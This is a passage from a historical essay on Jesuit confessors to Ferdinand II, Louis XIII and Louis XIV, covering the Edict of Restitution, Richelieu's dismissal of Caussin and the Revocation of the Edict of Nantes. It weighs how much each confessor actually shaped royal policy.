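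Ferdinand issued the Edict of Restitution on 6 March 1629. The Peace of Augsburg had made Lutheranism legal in the empire in 1555, and Catholics read it as barring Protestants from taking any more church property. Ferdinand now ordered them to return everything they had taken since. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Catholic Triumph*, this meant more than a dozen prince-bishoprics (territories that bishops ruled as princes) and some 500 monasteries and other foundations. Some of the smaller Protestant states might not have survived the loss. Ferdinand issued the edict on his own authority, bypassing the Imperial Diet, the assembly that normally made the empire's laws.

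Standard accounts give Lamormaini much of the credit or blame for the Edict of Restitution. EBSCO's *Edict of Restitution* states that Ferdinand issued the edict "acting upon the advice of" his confessor. Bireley's *Religion and Politics in the Age of the Counterreformation* (1981) documented Lamormaini's influence in detail and found that a court confessor could be crucial in forming policy. Lamormaini certainly wanted the restitution that Ferdinand ordered, but the last part of the influence test is whether Ferdinand would have ordered it without his confessor's advice.

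Ferdinand would probably have ordered something like the Edict anyway. He had followed the same principle at Graz, and Maximilian was pressing him to take a harder line with Protestants. He was also a strict legalist. According to America's *Ferdinand II, Counter-Reformation Emperor, 1578-1637*, which discusses Bireley's later biography, the emperor's narrow reading of the Peace of Augsburg led him to assume that he could impose it once he had beaten his main enemies. Bireley calls the Edict "overreach", and the mistake was consistent with Ferdinand's own way of thinking.

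Becan's record is the best evidence on the other side. He had accepted that a Catholic ruler could tolerate Protestants in Lower Austria as a lesser evil. Lamormaini disagreed, though he did not always win the argument. So two learned Jesuits could give the same emperor opposite advice about the same kind of sin. Ferdinand would probably have demanded some church land back with either man as his confessor, but a confessor like Becan could have told him that he could settle for less with a clear conscience.

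Lamormaini's influence is easier to see in what happened to recovered church property. He planned to use its revenues to fund Jesuit colleges across northern Germany, and Catholic Answers' *Wilhelm Lamormaini* credits him with getting the property used to spread the faith. He apparently wanted nothing for himself, but other religious groups in Austria still resented how much he wanted for his order. Braun, a historian who reviewed *The Jesuits and the Thirty Years War*, writes that Lamormaini's "offensive eagerness" to get restored property for the Jesuits seems to have badly damaged their reputation there.

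Ferdinand's enemies said that the Jesuits ruled the empire, and some suspected that the pope controlled the Jesuits. But the papacy declined to give an opinion on the Edict of Restitution, because it could not publicly endorse the Peace of Augsburg, on which he had based it.

### Regensburg, 1630

Ferdinand met the empire's electors, the seven princes who chose the emperor, at Regensburg from June to November 1630. Nearly thirty Jesuits came in the princes' retinues and crowded into the local college. Early on, Lamormaini and Contzen met the confessors of the archbishops of Mainz and Cologne at Amberg, a day's walk away.

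Four Jesuit confessors met on their own during a conference of princes, much as readers of the forged *Monita* would have imagined, but they did not agree. Lamormaini wrote to Rome that God had helped the emperor so far and that he hoped this would continue. Reinhard Ziegler, the confessor from Mainz, was less hopeful. Lamormaini and Contzen then carried messages between Ferdinand and Maximilian at a crucial point in the talks, which Acquaviva would hardly have approved. They also quarrelled violently over how to reorganise the imperial army. Contzen later circulated a manuscript attacking the Spanish and imperial armies. His criticism of the Habsburgs became so bitter that Lamormaini begged Vitelleschi to expel Contzen from the order, but Vitelleschi made excuses for him.

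Lamormaini and Contzen still agreed on the Edict, at least. They held that God had offered the Catholic princes a chance to restore justice in the empire, and that refusing it would be a sin. If Ferdinand accepted this, compromise with the Protestants became a case of conscience rather than a matter of strategy, and his confessor would be the one who had to absolve him.

Johann Ulrich von Eggenberg, Ferdinand's first minister, led the Catholics who wanted concessions. They argued that Catholics should consolidate their gains rather than risk them by seeking more. They also argued from theology that God had told the Hebrews of the Old Testament to fight certain wars and had promised to help them, but had made nobody such a promise about Germany in 1630. Anyone who claimed to know that God wanted this war to continue was therefore claiming a private revelation.

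The moderates had a much stronger argument. Lamormaini and Contzen took Catholic victories as evidence of God's will, but had no way of distinguishing God's help from good generals or weak enemies. When the Catholics later lost, Contzen did not change his mind, and wrote a long manuscript blaming the sins of the German clergy. By this reasoning, no battle could ever show that the policy was wrong, because victories were taken as proof of God's support and defeats were blamed on priests.

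The Catholic princes refused to compromise on the Edict, even though the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus had landed an army in northern Germany in July. The Protestants were just as stubborn. Ferdinand followed the course that Lamormaini, his confessor, had told him God required, although his first minister, whom he also trusted, was urging the opposite. That decision is stronger evidence of Lamormaini's influence than the Edict itself.

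Maximilian later blamed the failure at Regensburg on the opposition of the militant Jesuits. He had an obvious motive to blame them, because he had been on their side. Laurentius Forer, a Jesuit who had once been a militant himself, complained in the 1640s that princes' councillors often diverted resentment from themselves by attributing to confessors actions the confessors had never thought of. Forer was defending his own order, but his complaint is a good reason not to rely on Maximilian's word alone.

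### The theologians of 1635

Saxony and Brandenburg, the two large Protestant states that had stayed loyal to the emperor, joined Gustavus Adolphus in 1631, largely because the Catholics would not compromise on the Edict. That September he destroyed the main Catholic army at Breitenfeld, in Saxony. In 1632 Swedish troops occupied Munich for a time, and Maximilian and Contzen fled.

Many people in Vienna blamed the Jesuits for the war. Cardinal Péter Pázmány, the head of the Hungarian church and a former colleague of Lamormaini's at Graz, reported that nearly the whole kingdom wanted the confessor gone from court. On 25 February 1632 Vitelleschi wrote to Lamormaini that complaints were reaching Rome "from nearly all the provinces of Germany". As he often did, he listed the complaints without saying that he believed them.

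Ferdinand sometimes asked Lamormaini to find out what other Jesuits thought about a difficult question, as the 1602 instruction advised. Critics made an especially serious complaint about how he did this. They said he tried to persuade the other Jesuits of his own view and, when he failed, tried to keep their opinions from reaching the emperor. If this was true, Ferdinand could think he was hearing the considered judgment of several theologians when he was hearing only Lamormaini's. The critics also said that Lamormaini canvassed for support at court and attacked people who disagreed with him. Ferdinand was unmoved, and assured his confessor that he awaited "the confusion of his enemies and of all the political councilors".

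A Catholic victory at Nördlingen in September 1634 restored some balance and gave Ferdinand a chance to make peace with most of the German Protestants, but peace required him to retreat from the Edict. He first wanted to know whether he could sign in good conscience. Rather than leave the question to Lamormaini, he put it to a conference of theologians, which met in Vienna from 5 to 16 February 1635. None of the other twenty-three men there spoke as much as Lamormaini, but most of them opposed him, and two of these opponents were Jesuits.

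They rejected his argument from God's providence. Many of them also said that theologians should set out the moral principles of war and peace and that lay councillors should apply them. Acquaviva had never managed to draw that line between moral counsel and political advice. Juan de Ribera, who had told Philip III that friars were beginners in affairs of state, would have welcomed it. On this view, a theologian could tell Ferdinand that he might tolerate a lesser evil to avoid a greater one, but his generals and ministers would have to tell him which evil was greater.

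Ferdinand agreed to the Peace of Prague on 30 May 1635. History Learning's *Peace of Prague* explains that the treaty restored the position of 1627, before the Edict. Saxony and most of the other Protestant states returned to the emperor's side, though France and Sweden kept fighting.

The conference is good evidence that Lamormaini had real influence, since Ferdinand would not have needed twelve days of theological discussion if he had not taken his confessor's warnings seriously. It also suggests that a ruler could set those warnings aside with a clear conscience if enough respected theologians told him he could. Ferdinand may already have decided to sign the peace and wanted permission more than advice. He followed the majority, and Lamormaini lost most of his political influence after 1635, but the two men remained close until Ferdinand died early in 1637.

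### A different emperor

Ferdinand III gave his confessor less political influence than his father had. In March 1637 the secretary of the papal ambassador in Vienna explained that Lamormaini had influenced the old emperor by treating everything as a matter of conscience, and that the new emperor said he meant to proceed differently. Ferdinand III chose Johannes Gans, a Jesuit preacher who enjoyed dining well with the courtiers and whom Vitelleschi cautioned about his diet. Gans could still see the emperor, but Ferdinand III kept him out of political deliberations, which Gans accepted, sometimes reluctantly. In 1641 Gans said that the Edict was chiefly responsible for the empire's troubles and that a few zealous but politically inexperienced advisers had produced it.

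Bireley notes that Ferdinand III was no less religious than his father. He too had a Jesuit confessor, but did not let the confessor make policy, which makes the two reigns a useful comparison. It is an imperfect one, because the militants had failed by 1637 and even Lamormaini might have struggled to revive their programme.

In Munich, by contrast, Johannes Vervaux succeeded Contzen in 1635 and took a larger formal part in politics than Contzen had. He sat in on the privy council and went on a diplomatic mission to Paris in 1645. Vervaux was a moderate and encouraged Maximilian's move towards peace, but he did not cause it, because Maximilian had his own reasons. Reinhardt, reviewing *The Jesuits and the Thirty Years War*, likewise argues that the princes' choice of moderate confessors at both courts was a sign that policy had changed.

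### Coton and two kings of France

The Jesuits in Paris started from a much weaker position. In December 1594 a former pupil of their Paris school, the College of Clermont, tried to kill Henry IV, and the Parlement of Paris, the kingdom's highest law court, expelled the order from much of France. Bireley explains in his reply to Braun that this could not have happened in Bavaria, because the Reformation had so weakened the older religious orders and the clergy in Germany that Catholic princes relied on the Jesuits. The French clergy had suffered less, and the Jesuits there faced strong Catholic rivals in the universities and among the Paris priests, who resented interference from Rome. Only the king and his ministers could protect the order from these rivals.

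Pierre Coton won that protection largely through charm. Henry had been a Protestant until 1593 and distrusted the Jesuits. A member of a papal mission introduced Coton to him, and Henry liked his conversation, asked him to preach and was delighted with the sermon. Coton was acting as his confessor by 1602, though he did not formally receive the post until 1608, and the two became close friends. In September 1603 Henry allowed the Jesuits to return to all of France on condition that they swore allegiance to the crown. Within five months, thirty-two towns had applied for Jesuit colleges.

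Coton probably made a difference here, but Henry had already promised to work for the Jesuits' return, as a condition of Pope Clement VIII lifting his excommunication in 1595. Henry did little about it for several years. Coton's friendship plausibly explains why he finally kept the promise, and did so with some warmth.

Elsewhere, Henry kept his affection for Coton apart from his policy. He refused to let the Jesuits reopen the College of Clermont, their most important school in France, and he protected the privileges of French Protestants. When an assassin killed him in May 1610, he was about to march into Jülich-Cleves, a small German duchy that the Catholic emperor's troops had occupied.

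Henry's widow, Marie de Medici, governed as regent and kept Coton on as confessor to her nine-year-old son, Louis XIII. Coton supported early on the plan to marry Louis and his sister into the Spanish royal family, which also suited the pope. After the weddings in 1615, the duke of Lerma thanked Coton for helping to bring them about. Lerma's thanks confirm that Coton helped, but they are weak evidence that he changed the outcome, because Marie made the alliance herself.

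Coton's attachment to Marie ended his time at court. In April 1617 Louis's supporters killed Concino Concini, Marie's hated favourite, and sent her to Blois. Louis's favourite, Charles de Luynes, thought Coton too sympathetic to her. The papal ambassador, Guido Bentivoglio, reported that Coton was pleading her case with the king. Bentivoglio also thought that Coton was involved in too much court business and leaned towards Spain, and he recommended that Rome speak to Vitelleschi about removing him. Coton was ready to go, and he left in May with a warm letter from Louis praising his long service.

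Coton's successor, Jean Arnoux, was already Luynes's confessor, so the king and his favourite now confessed to the same priest. Luynes then helped the Jesuits reopen the College of Clermont, for which Vitelleschi thanked him. Henry had withheld the college from them for years while Coton was his friend, but they got it soon after accepting Coton's departure without resistance.

### Richelieu's confessors

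Richelieu became chief minister in 1624 and allied France with Protestant powers against the Habsburgs. This lost him the support of the devout party, a group of Catholics at court who wanted him to concentrate on fighting heresy at home. Université de Limoges' *Conjoncture religieuse 1598 1685* (2019) describes how he defeated them in 1630, in the crisis known as the Day of the Dupes. Louis sided with his minister, had one of the party's leaders arrested and another beheaded, and exiled his own mother.

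Jean Suffren was Louis's confessor for most of this struggle. Lamormaini suggested that the two work together for peace between their masters, but Suffren refused in a letter of January 1630. He accepted that Lamormaini meant well, but severely criticised Jesuits who left preaching, teaching and confession for politics. Because they had no experience of politics, he wrote, other people deceived and manipulated them. This damaged the trust on which their ordinary ministry depended.

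The warning is sensible, and it fairly describes Lamormaini's weakness as a political adviser. But Suffren was involved in politics too, though he gave Richelieu no trouble. Later in the same letter he defended Richelieu's policy in Italy, and when the king and the cardinal were apart, he often reported to Richelieu on the king's changing moods.

### Caussin's nine months

In March 1637 Richelieu had Nicolas Caussin appointed confessor to the king, a choice he soon regretted. Caussin was a successful preacher, but Richelieu chose him because of his popular book *The Holy Court* (1624), which argued that a person could live a full Christian life at court.

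In 1629 Caussin published part of the book separately, as an account of Charlemagne's victory over the Saxons. In the preface he invited readers to see in it the ruin of heresy by the present king's armies. *Introduction* (Conte 2007), the opening essay of a collection on Caussin, discusses the view that he intended the book as a comment on France's attitude to Protestant states. If so, a closer reading might have warned Richelieu that the new confessor would dislike his alliances.

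Caussin told the king that Richelieu's policies were disrupting peace efforts and placing heavy burdens on the French people, especially the poor. Reinhardt adds that Caussin wanted France to support the Catholic powers. Caussin drew on an old part of the confessor's job, since a king who ruined his subjects with taxes for an unnecessary war might well have sinned. He did not use Lamormaini's argument that God had called Catholics to a just religious war.

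He also urged Louis to make peace with his mother, Marie. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Nicolas Caussin*, he persuaded the king that there would be no peace in the kingdom, or in his own soul, until he recalled her and the other banished members of the royal family. Marie had been Richelieu's great enemy, and Louis could not bring her back without endangering his minister. Caussin's appeal to conscience was effective because it presented this politically dangerous step as a son's reconciliation with his mother.

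The third subject was Louise de La Fayette, one of the queen's maids of honour, whom Louis loved. Conte links Caussin's disgrace both to his role in relation to her and to his advice on foreign policy. She adds that his time as confessor remains obscure despite several modern studies, because Richelieu concealed the evidence so effectively.

Richelieu had Caussin dismissed in December 1637 and banished to Quimper, at the far end of Brittany. Richelieu accused him of putting false scruples into the king's mind and of disloyal, almost treasonable contacts with another royal chaplain. Caussin stayed in Quimper until both Richelieu and Louis had died.

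People soon gave other reasons for his fall. Antoine Arnauld, a leading Jansenist, claimed that it came from a dispute over repentance. The Jansenists were a strict Catholic movement and bitter opponents of the Jesuits. He said Caussin had told Louis that attrition, sorrow that comes only from fear of hell, was not enough for forgiveness, and that the king also had to love God. A confessor who taught this would have had more leverage, because a frightened king could no longer be sure that his absolution had worked. But the story suited Arnauld, because in it a Jesuit suffered for a doctrine that the Jansenists held. The Catholic Encyclopedia rejects his account and notes that even Caussin's unfriendly biographers accept the political explanation.

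Another account of Caussin's fall comes from letters he is said to have given a friend shortly before he died. According to the biographical entry *Caussin, Nicholas*, extracts from them state that he fell because he "would not reveal" something. If he meant what the king had told him in confession, the seal forbade him to reveal it to anyone, even a cardinal. Richelieu plausibly wanted reports, since Suffren had supplied them, but a disgraced confessor would also have liked to be remembered for keeping a secret.

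These accounts could all be partly true. Caussin could have argued for Marie's return, held Louis to a strict standard of repentance and refused to inform on him. The evidence is strongest for his advice about Marie and the war, which would have been enough for Richelieu to want him removed. Historians disagree more about how Caussin went about it. Reinhardt describes his advice as part of a large court plot against the cardinal. Bireley describes him as surprisingly naive, realising too late that Richelieu valued obedience in a confessor above everything else.

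By the influence test, Caussin achieved almost nothing. He asked for peace and for the queen mother's return, but Louis continued the war and never recalled his mother, who died abroad in 1642. The Catholic Encyclopedia asserts that the king relied on Caussin "implicitly". Perhaps he did in private, but he needed Richelieu more than he needed any particular priest, and he let Richelieu send Caussin away after nine months. Eggenberg had also faced a confessor who opposed his policy, Lamormaini, but never removed him because Ferdinand refused to allow it.

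### A superior general with little control

Nobody in the order publicly defended Caussin. Vitelleschi normally stood by confessors when people complained about them, but Caussin was the exception, and Reinhardt writes that Vitelleschi fully supported his removal. Bireley found no criticism of Richelieu anywhere in Vitelleschi's correspondence and describes the letters to the cardinal as unusually obsequious. The French Jesuits had fifty-eight colleges by 1623 and vivid memories of their expulsion. Their enemies blamed them for whatever got in Richelieu's way, but Fouqueray (1925) emphasises in *Histoire de la Compagnie de Jésus en France* that the cardinal was also their protector. They were unwilling to risk losing his protection by defending one confessor.

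Vitelleschi had treated Contzen very differently in 1629. Some Munich Jesuits complained that people associated Contzen with Maximilian's unpopular taxes and that this was harming their pastoral work. Vitelleschi advised Contzen to try to keep his counsel to the prince secret and to consult other Jesuits before giving it. When Contzen offered to resign, Vitelleschi refused to consider it and told the head of the province to take measures against Contzen's critics. Maximilian wanted to keep his confessor, and the Jesuits in Bavaria depended on Maximilian.

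Lamormaini was the hardest of all to control. Nearly 1,000 of Vitelleschi's letters to him survive from between 1624 and 1635, compared with about 125 to Contzen. Braun thinks every letter to these independent-minded confessors shows how little the superior general could do with a Jesuit who had a ruler's trust, which slightly overstates the case. Many of the letters to Lamormaini only recommended Italian noblemen who were passing through Vienna or wanted a post in the army. Vitelleschi also supported the militants until the defeats of 1631, so for most of those years he was encouraging Lamormaini to do what Lamormaini was already doing. The letters from 1632 are a better test of Braun's claim, because by then Vitelleschi had real doubts. He reminded Lamormaini of the rules, but removing him was never an option because Ferdinand would not have permitted it.

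Olivares assumed that Vitelleschi had more power than this. He was furious with Lamormaini for temporarily obstructing Spain's attempts to get the emperor's help in a war over the Italian duchy of Mantua. In November 1631 he summoned seven leading Spanish Jesuits to Madrid and told them that the order was working against Spain. He pointed out that twenty-four of its provinces lay in Spanish territory. He threatened to increase royal control over the Jesuits in Spain and forbid ministers to confess to them unless Vitelleschi restrained Lamormaini. Vitelleschi sent a calm defence and had Lamormaini write to explain himself. Olivares was not satisfied, but he did not carry out his threats, perhaps because his own new confessor, the Jesuit Francisco Aguado, talked him out of it.

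Bireley's comparison of the courts largely refutes the idea that the Jesuits had a single policy. Suffren defended the French war in Italy, which went against the emperor's interests, Aguado thought the Spanish were defending themselves against the French, and Gans condemned the Edict that Lamormaini had championed. Vitelleschi spent much of his time trying to stop one king from punishing the order for what a Jesuit had said to another king.

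He died in February 1645, and the order's next congregation met that November. Pope Innocent X asked the delegates to consider whether Jesuits were too involved in secular business. Nicasius Widuman, Vervaux's superior in southern Germany, questioned whether the ban covered peace talks, taxes, alliances or the expulsion of heretics, since these seemed to him matters for a prince's conscience. Aguado wanted to stop superiors general from allowing any exceptions. Several delegates protested that princes forced political work on Jesuits who could not safely refuse it. The congregation eventually told the pope that the existing rules only needed stricter enforcement.

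## Louis XIV's Jesuit confessors and the decline of the post, 1675–1764

After Caussin's fall, few French confessors challenged a minister over war or taxes. François de La Chaise, the most successful of the confessors who followed Caussin, heard Louis XIV's confessions from 1675 until he died in January 1709. His influence came mainly from advising the king on who should become a bishop or an abbot.

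The best-known portrait of him is by the duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier who assumes in his memoirs that royal confessors had enormous power. The historian Joseph Bergin (2007), in *The royal confessor and his rivals in seventeenth-century France*, argues that only Louis XIV's confessors did. Earlier confessors seldom lasted long, and they competed with archbishops of Paris, cardinals who served as chief minister, and the grand almoner, who headed the king's chapel. Bergin sees nothing inevitable in Louis's arrangement, which did not last beyond his reign.

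### Filling a vacant bishopric

Under the Concordat of Bologna of 1516, the king of France nominated bishops and the heads of most monasteries, and the pope confirmed them. Bergin's *Kings, Patrons and Bishops* counts about 255 new bishops between 1595 and 1643, or five to six a year. The holder of a monastic post often did not live as a monk. According to *Une institution méconnue*, outsiders drew the income of about 450 priories, small monasteries with no resident community, and they could draw the income of abbeys too. After 1615 the abbot of Bèze, in Burgundy, was a thirteen-year-old boy, the great-nephew of a bishop, and his father exploited the property for a dozen years. Families wanted such posts, and Roger de Bussy-Rabutin, a disgraced courtier, was among those who lobbied La Chaise, on behalf of his son.

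When the holder of a church post died, moved or resigned, relatives and patrons wrote to anyone who might speak to the king. The confessor sorted the candidates and discussed them with Louis in private. Louis usually settled the list on one of the few days a year when he took communion, so the confessor who had just absolved him was also with him when he filled the posts.

The chosen man received a royal certificate of nomination. Church officials enquired into his age, learning and morals and sent the results to Rome. If the pope was satisfied, he issued bulls, the sealed documents that conferred the office, and other bishops consecrated the nominee. The new bishop also swore loyalty to the king.

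An appointment could still be disputed late in the process. *Journal de l'abbé Le Dieu* describes one such dispute, which arose after Louis named André-Hercule de Fleury bishop of Fréjus in 1698. Fleury had his papal bulls and was preparing for his consecration when his predecessor, Luc d'Aquin, claimed the right to withdraw his own resignation. Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet, the bishop of Meaux, sent the king a memorandum on the matter in August 1699. New difficulties followed, and the foreign minister consulted Bossuet again. The royal council took Bossuet's advice, and Fleury became a bishop.

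Louis chose his bishops carefully. In *Crown, Church, and Episcopate Under Louis XIV*, Bergin describes the typical bishop as having a theology degree, some experience in lesser posts and a certain maturity. A good family helped, and Bergin finds that no single set of rules ever applied. This left a confessor plenty of room to influence the choice between acceptable candidates, but he would probably have struggled to persuade the king to appoint an ignorant favourite. Advising on appointments was also the work La Chaise was best qualified to do. He had been rector of the Jesuit college at Lyons and then head of the province, so he had practice in judging priests, and Louis had some reason to trust his competence here.

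La Chaise never had this business to himself. François de Harlay, the archbishop of Paris, dominated it until his death in 1695, according to Bryant's *Françoise d'Aubigné, Marquise de Maintenon* (2001). In 1700 Louis revived the council of conscience, a committee on church affairs that had existed in the 1640s. La Chaise now had to share monthly meetings with the king, the new archbishop, Louis-Antoine de Noailles, and the bishop of Chartres, Paul Godet des Marais. Both bishops were allies of his rival, Madame de Maintenon. She wrote to Noailles in February 1701 that the Jesuits had never been weaker and that "le bonhomme", the old fellow, no longer had any credit, though she may have exaggerated because she was trying to encourage him.

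### The king's mistresses

Catholics had to confess and take communion at least once a year, at Easter, and the whole court would notice if the king did not. When La Chaise took office, Louis's mistress was Madame de Montespan, a married woman who had already borne him several children. Under Trent's rules, Louis could not receive valid absolution while he meant to go back to her.

In Holy Week 1675 a priest at Versailles refused to absolve Montespan. Bossuet, then tutor to the king's heir, persuaded Louis to part from her, but the separation did not last. La Chaise apparently preferred to avoid such confrontations. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Francois de La Chaise* (1911) repeats a story that he more than once fell conveniently ill at Easter and so did not have to absolve the king. If the story is true, he avoided both condoning the adultery and risking his post by condemning it, but he also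 gave up his leverage at the time of year when it was greatest.

Louis eventually gave up Montespan. Britannica and the Catholic Encyclopedia's *François d'Aix de la Chaise* both credit La Chaise, with Maintenon's help. He probably did ask Louis to leave Montespan, but by 1679 the king had taken up with a younger woman, Angélique de Fontanges, and a king afraid for his soul would have given up adultery rather than changed mistresses. La Chaise may have had more effect after the queen died in 1683, when, by the Catholic Encyclopedia's account, he advised Louis to marry Maintenon. Louis was already devoted to her, so the advice was easy to take, and he married her in secret with La Chaise present.

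### The quarrel with Rome

La Chaise belonged to an order with a special duty of obedience to the pope. For much of his time at court, the king was quarrelling with the pope over the *régale*, the king's right to collect the revenues of a vacant bishopric and fill some of its lesser benefices. Many dioceses had always been exempt. On 10 February 1673, according to *The Droit de Regale*, Louis claimed the right in almost all of them and summoned the bishops of formerly exempt dioceses to register their oaths of allegiance with the royal audit court.

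Pope Innocent XI protested, but in 1682 an assembly of the French clergy backed the king and declared limits to papal authority. Innocent retaliated by refusing to issue bulls confirming nominees who had taken part, and by 1688 about thirty-five dioceses had no properly installed bishop. La Chaise could help Louis choose nominees, but he could not make the pope confirm them.

According to Britannica, La Chaise supported the king's claim and used his influence at Rome to soothe the papal authorities. He sided with his employer, much as Suffren had sided with Richelieu, although enemies of the Jesuits had long warned that a Jesuit confessor would serve the pope. La Chaise cannot have started the quarrel, because Louis had issued the declaration two years before appointing him.

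### The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes

Henry IV's Edict of Nantes of 1598 had allowed French Protestants to worship in certain places and to hold public office. Louis revoked it on 18 October 1685. He gave Protestant ministers fifteen days to leave France or be sent to the galleys, and forbade other Protestants to leave. Johnston, in *Elie Benoist, Historian of the Edict of Nantes*, puts the number who fled illegally at several hundred thousand.

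Two encyclopedias published within about a year of each other disagree over La Chaise's part in the Revocation. Britannica holds him "largely responsible" for it but not for the brutal treatment of Protestants. The Catholic Encyclopedia says the extent of his involvement is unknown, though he probably favoured the Revocation, as most French Catholics did. It rejects the charge that he recommended violence, and cites Saint-Simon and Voltaire, neither of them sympathetic to the Jesuits, on his kindness. It adds that a letter he supposedly wrote to a Jesuit at the English court about wiping out Protestantism is a forgery.

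Neither entry cites a document in which La Chaise asks Louis to revoke the edict. Older reference works are unreliable about his life in general. These two disagree about whether the king gave him the land that became the Père-Lachaise cemetery in Paris, and From Old Books' *Chaise, Francis De La* dates a meeting between him and Cardinal Mazarin to 1663, two years after Mazarin died.

Nineteenth-century historians often assigned credit or blame for the Revocation of the Edict of Nantes to suit their own side. Puaux and Sabatier, in *Études sur la révocation de l'édit de Nantes*, a Protestant work of 1886, collected examples from Catholic writers. One gave the glory to the king. Another gave it to Louvois, the war minister, and thought that the Revocation had saved France. A third, whose history was standard reading in seminaries, blamed the Protestants for being traitors. Puaux and Sabatier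 complained that these writers were skilfully clearing the Church of any part in the Revocation.

So the first question of the influence test has no firm answer, although La Chaise very likely approved. The evidence on whether Louis would have acted anyway is much better. Johnston follows the pressure on one congregation, at Alençon in Normandy, through the life of its minister, Elie Benoist. In the mid-1660s, about ten years before La Chaise came to court, the authorities ordered the demolition of its church in the centre of town. In 1676 they silenced one of Benoist's colleagues for six months because he had preached that people should obey God rather than men.

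In June 1681 Louis declared that Protestant children could convert from the age of seven. In practice, a child who made the sign of the cross or repeated a Hail Mary could legally be taken from his parents. Two years later the Assembly of the Clergy had a warning read in every Protestant church in France that threatened "incomparably more horrible" troubles if the congregations did not return to Catholicism. In October 1684 officials stopped all worship at Alençon because the elders could not produce some old account books.

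La Chaise was confessor for most of these years, so he could have encouraged the later measures, but he was one of many people pushing for action against Protestants. The clergy kept asking for more. In July 1685 their spokesman, Daniel de Cosnac, told Louis in person that the king had conquered new provinces only to restore bishops and altars there. Louvois's soldiers, lodged in Protestant homes, were forcing so many people to convert that Louis could claim in the Revocation that most Protestants had already become Catholics and no longer needed the edict. The chancellor who sealed the Revocation, Michel Le Tellier, was Louvois's father and no relation to the later confessor of the same name.

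Recent historians have not given La Chaise the leading part. Bergin thinks Louis XIV's confessors were unusually influential, but he attributes this to their changing role in court and Church politics, which is best documented in appointments. Reinhardt studied theologians' debates over Spain's 1609 expulsion of the Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity. The Revocation is the obvious French comparison, but Forrestal regrets that the French evidence is too thin for Reinhardt to make it.

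Louis would almost certainly have revoked the Edict of Nantes even with a different confessor. La Chaise might have slowed him by opposing the revocation. He could have argued, as Becan had with Ferdinand II, that a Catholic ruler may tolerate Protestants as a lesser evil, but there is no sign that he tried.

### Le Tellier, Port-Royal and Unigenitus

Louis kept La Chaise as his confessor even when the priest's mind was failing. When two Jesuits came to announce La Chaise's death, the king told them in front of the court that he had sometimes scolded him for being too good. La Chaise used to answer, "It is not I who am good; it is you who are hard." Saint-Simon tells this story in *Memoirs of Louis XIV and His Court and of the Regency*. He did not admire the Jesuits, but he wrote that La Chaise had done much good and never harmed anyone except in self-defence.

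Saint-Simon thought far worse of Michel Le Tellier, who succeeded La Chaise in 1709. He reported, on the word of the king's surgeon, Maréchal, that Louis picked another Jesuit because he was afraid of offending the order. New Advent's article on Le Tellier gives a more believable explanation, that Godet des Marais and the parish priest of Saint-Sulpice in Paris, both close to Maintenon, settled the choice. Le Tellier was then head of the Jesuits' Paris province and best known for a defence of the Jesuit missions in Asia that had displeased Rome.

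People have often blamed him for the destruction of Port-Royal, the convent near Versailles that was the spiritual home of the Jansenists. But Louis had disliked the Jansenists since his youth, when he associated them with the rebels of the civil wars of 1648–53. In 1679 his government stopped the convent from taking new novices, which meant that the community would gradually die out. In 1705 Louis obtained a new papal condemnation of Jansenist teaching. The nuns would accept it only with a reservation, and in 1708 the pope agreed to suppress the convent.

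Le Tellier became confessor early in 1709. That October, the Paris police removed the last few nuns, most of them elderly, from Port-Royal, and workmen later pulled down the buildings and dug up the graves. Le Tellier may well have urged Louis to be thorough, but the decision to close Port-Royal came before his appointment.

Maintenon spoke to the king every day. In 1701, before Le Tellier's time, she wrote to warn Archbishop Noailles that Louis suspected him of dealings with Jansenist sympathisers in Rome. She attributed this suspicion to other people who were talking and writing to the king, not to anything La Chaise had told him. In July 1710 she mentioned that Louis believed he had just given the diocese of Évreux an anti-Jansenist bishop, which evidently pleased him.

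Le Tellier's influence is clearer in the dispute over the bull *Unigenitus*. Pasquier Quesnel, a leading Jansenist, had written a popular devotional commentary on the New Testament, and Noailles had once recommended it. Clement XI condemned the book in 1708, again before Le Tellier's appointment, but this had little effect in France. In 1711 an intercepted letter appeared to show that people around Le Tellier were sending bishops a ready-written complaint about Noailles to forward to the king. Louis asked Rome for a stronger condemnation that autumn. In September 1713 Clement issued *Unigenitus*, which condemned 101 statements from the book.

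Le Tellier worked for a condemnation and got it. Louis would probably have sought something similar anyway, as he had in 1705. But Le Tellier's campaign seems to have turned a dispute about a book into an attack on Noailles, the archbishop of Paris, which made it far harder to settle. Noailles and several other bishops refused to accept the bull, and the French Church was still fighting over it forty years later.

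Britannica credits La Chaise with restraining Louis's zeal against the Jansenists. If he did, the change of confessor in 1709 mattered for much the same reason as the one in Vienna in 1624. The king's aims had not changed, but he no longer had a confessor urging moderation.

### The king's conscience becomes private

Confessors had meanwhile almost lost their claim to judge policy. Ministers since Richelieu had told them to keep to the king's private sins, arguing that all politics was reason of state, a matter of public necessity with its own rules. A king still answered to a priest for adultery, but no longer for a war or a tax. Forrestal reports that Reinhardt calls this outcome the privatisation of the royal conscience.

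Dewald explains that critics objected to the post for opposite reasons. Enthusiasts for absolute monarchy thought it improper for a priest to judge a king at all, while Jansenists complained that the Jesuits judged him too gently. By 1700 many people had concluded that a king's public acts could not be measured by the religious standards for ordinary people. On that view, a confessor could judge only the king's private conduct.

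In 1710, while France was losing a long war, Louis XIV imposed a heavy new tax and became visibly miserable. Saint-Simon, again relying on the surgeon's word, says the king confided his scruples to Le Tellier, who asked for a few days to think. Louis recovered his calm after Le Tellier reported that some of the ablest doctors of the Sorbonne, the Paris theology faculty, had decided that everything the king's subjects owned belonged to him, so the tax only took what was already his.

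Louis would not have got off so lightly under Azpilcueta's manual. Saint-Simon detested both Le Tellier and the tax and heard the story second-hand, so the theologians may have been more careful than he reports. But even in his version, Le Tellier did not suggest the tax or change its terms. Louis already needed the money and wanted his confessor to ease his conscience.

Louis died on 1 September 1715. The regent, Philip of Orléans, sent Le Tellier away from court and put Noailles in charge of a new council for church affairs. He also chose a confessor for the five-year-old Louis XV who was not a Jesuit. The Jesuits recovered the post in 1722, but they never regained the control of appointments that had gone with it. Fleury, the former bishop of Fréjus, took over that control when he became chief minister, and after he died in 1743 it passed to another bishop. This left the confessor responsible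 only for the king's private sins, which Louis XV did not want to give up.

In 1739 Louis XV stopped taking communion at Easter because he would not part from his mistresses. This ended the ceremony in which he touched people with scrofula, since a king had to be in a state of grace to perform it. His confessor could withhold absolution, but Louis, a healthy man in his twenties, was prepared to do without it.

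### Metz, 1744

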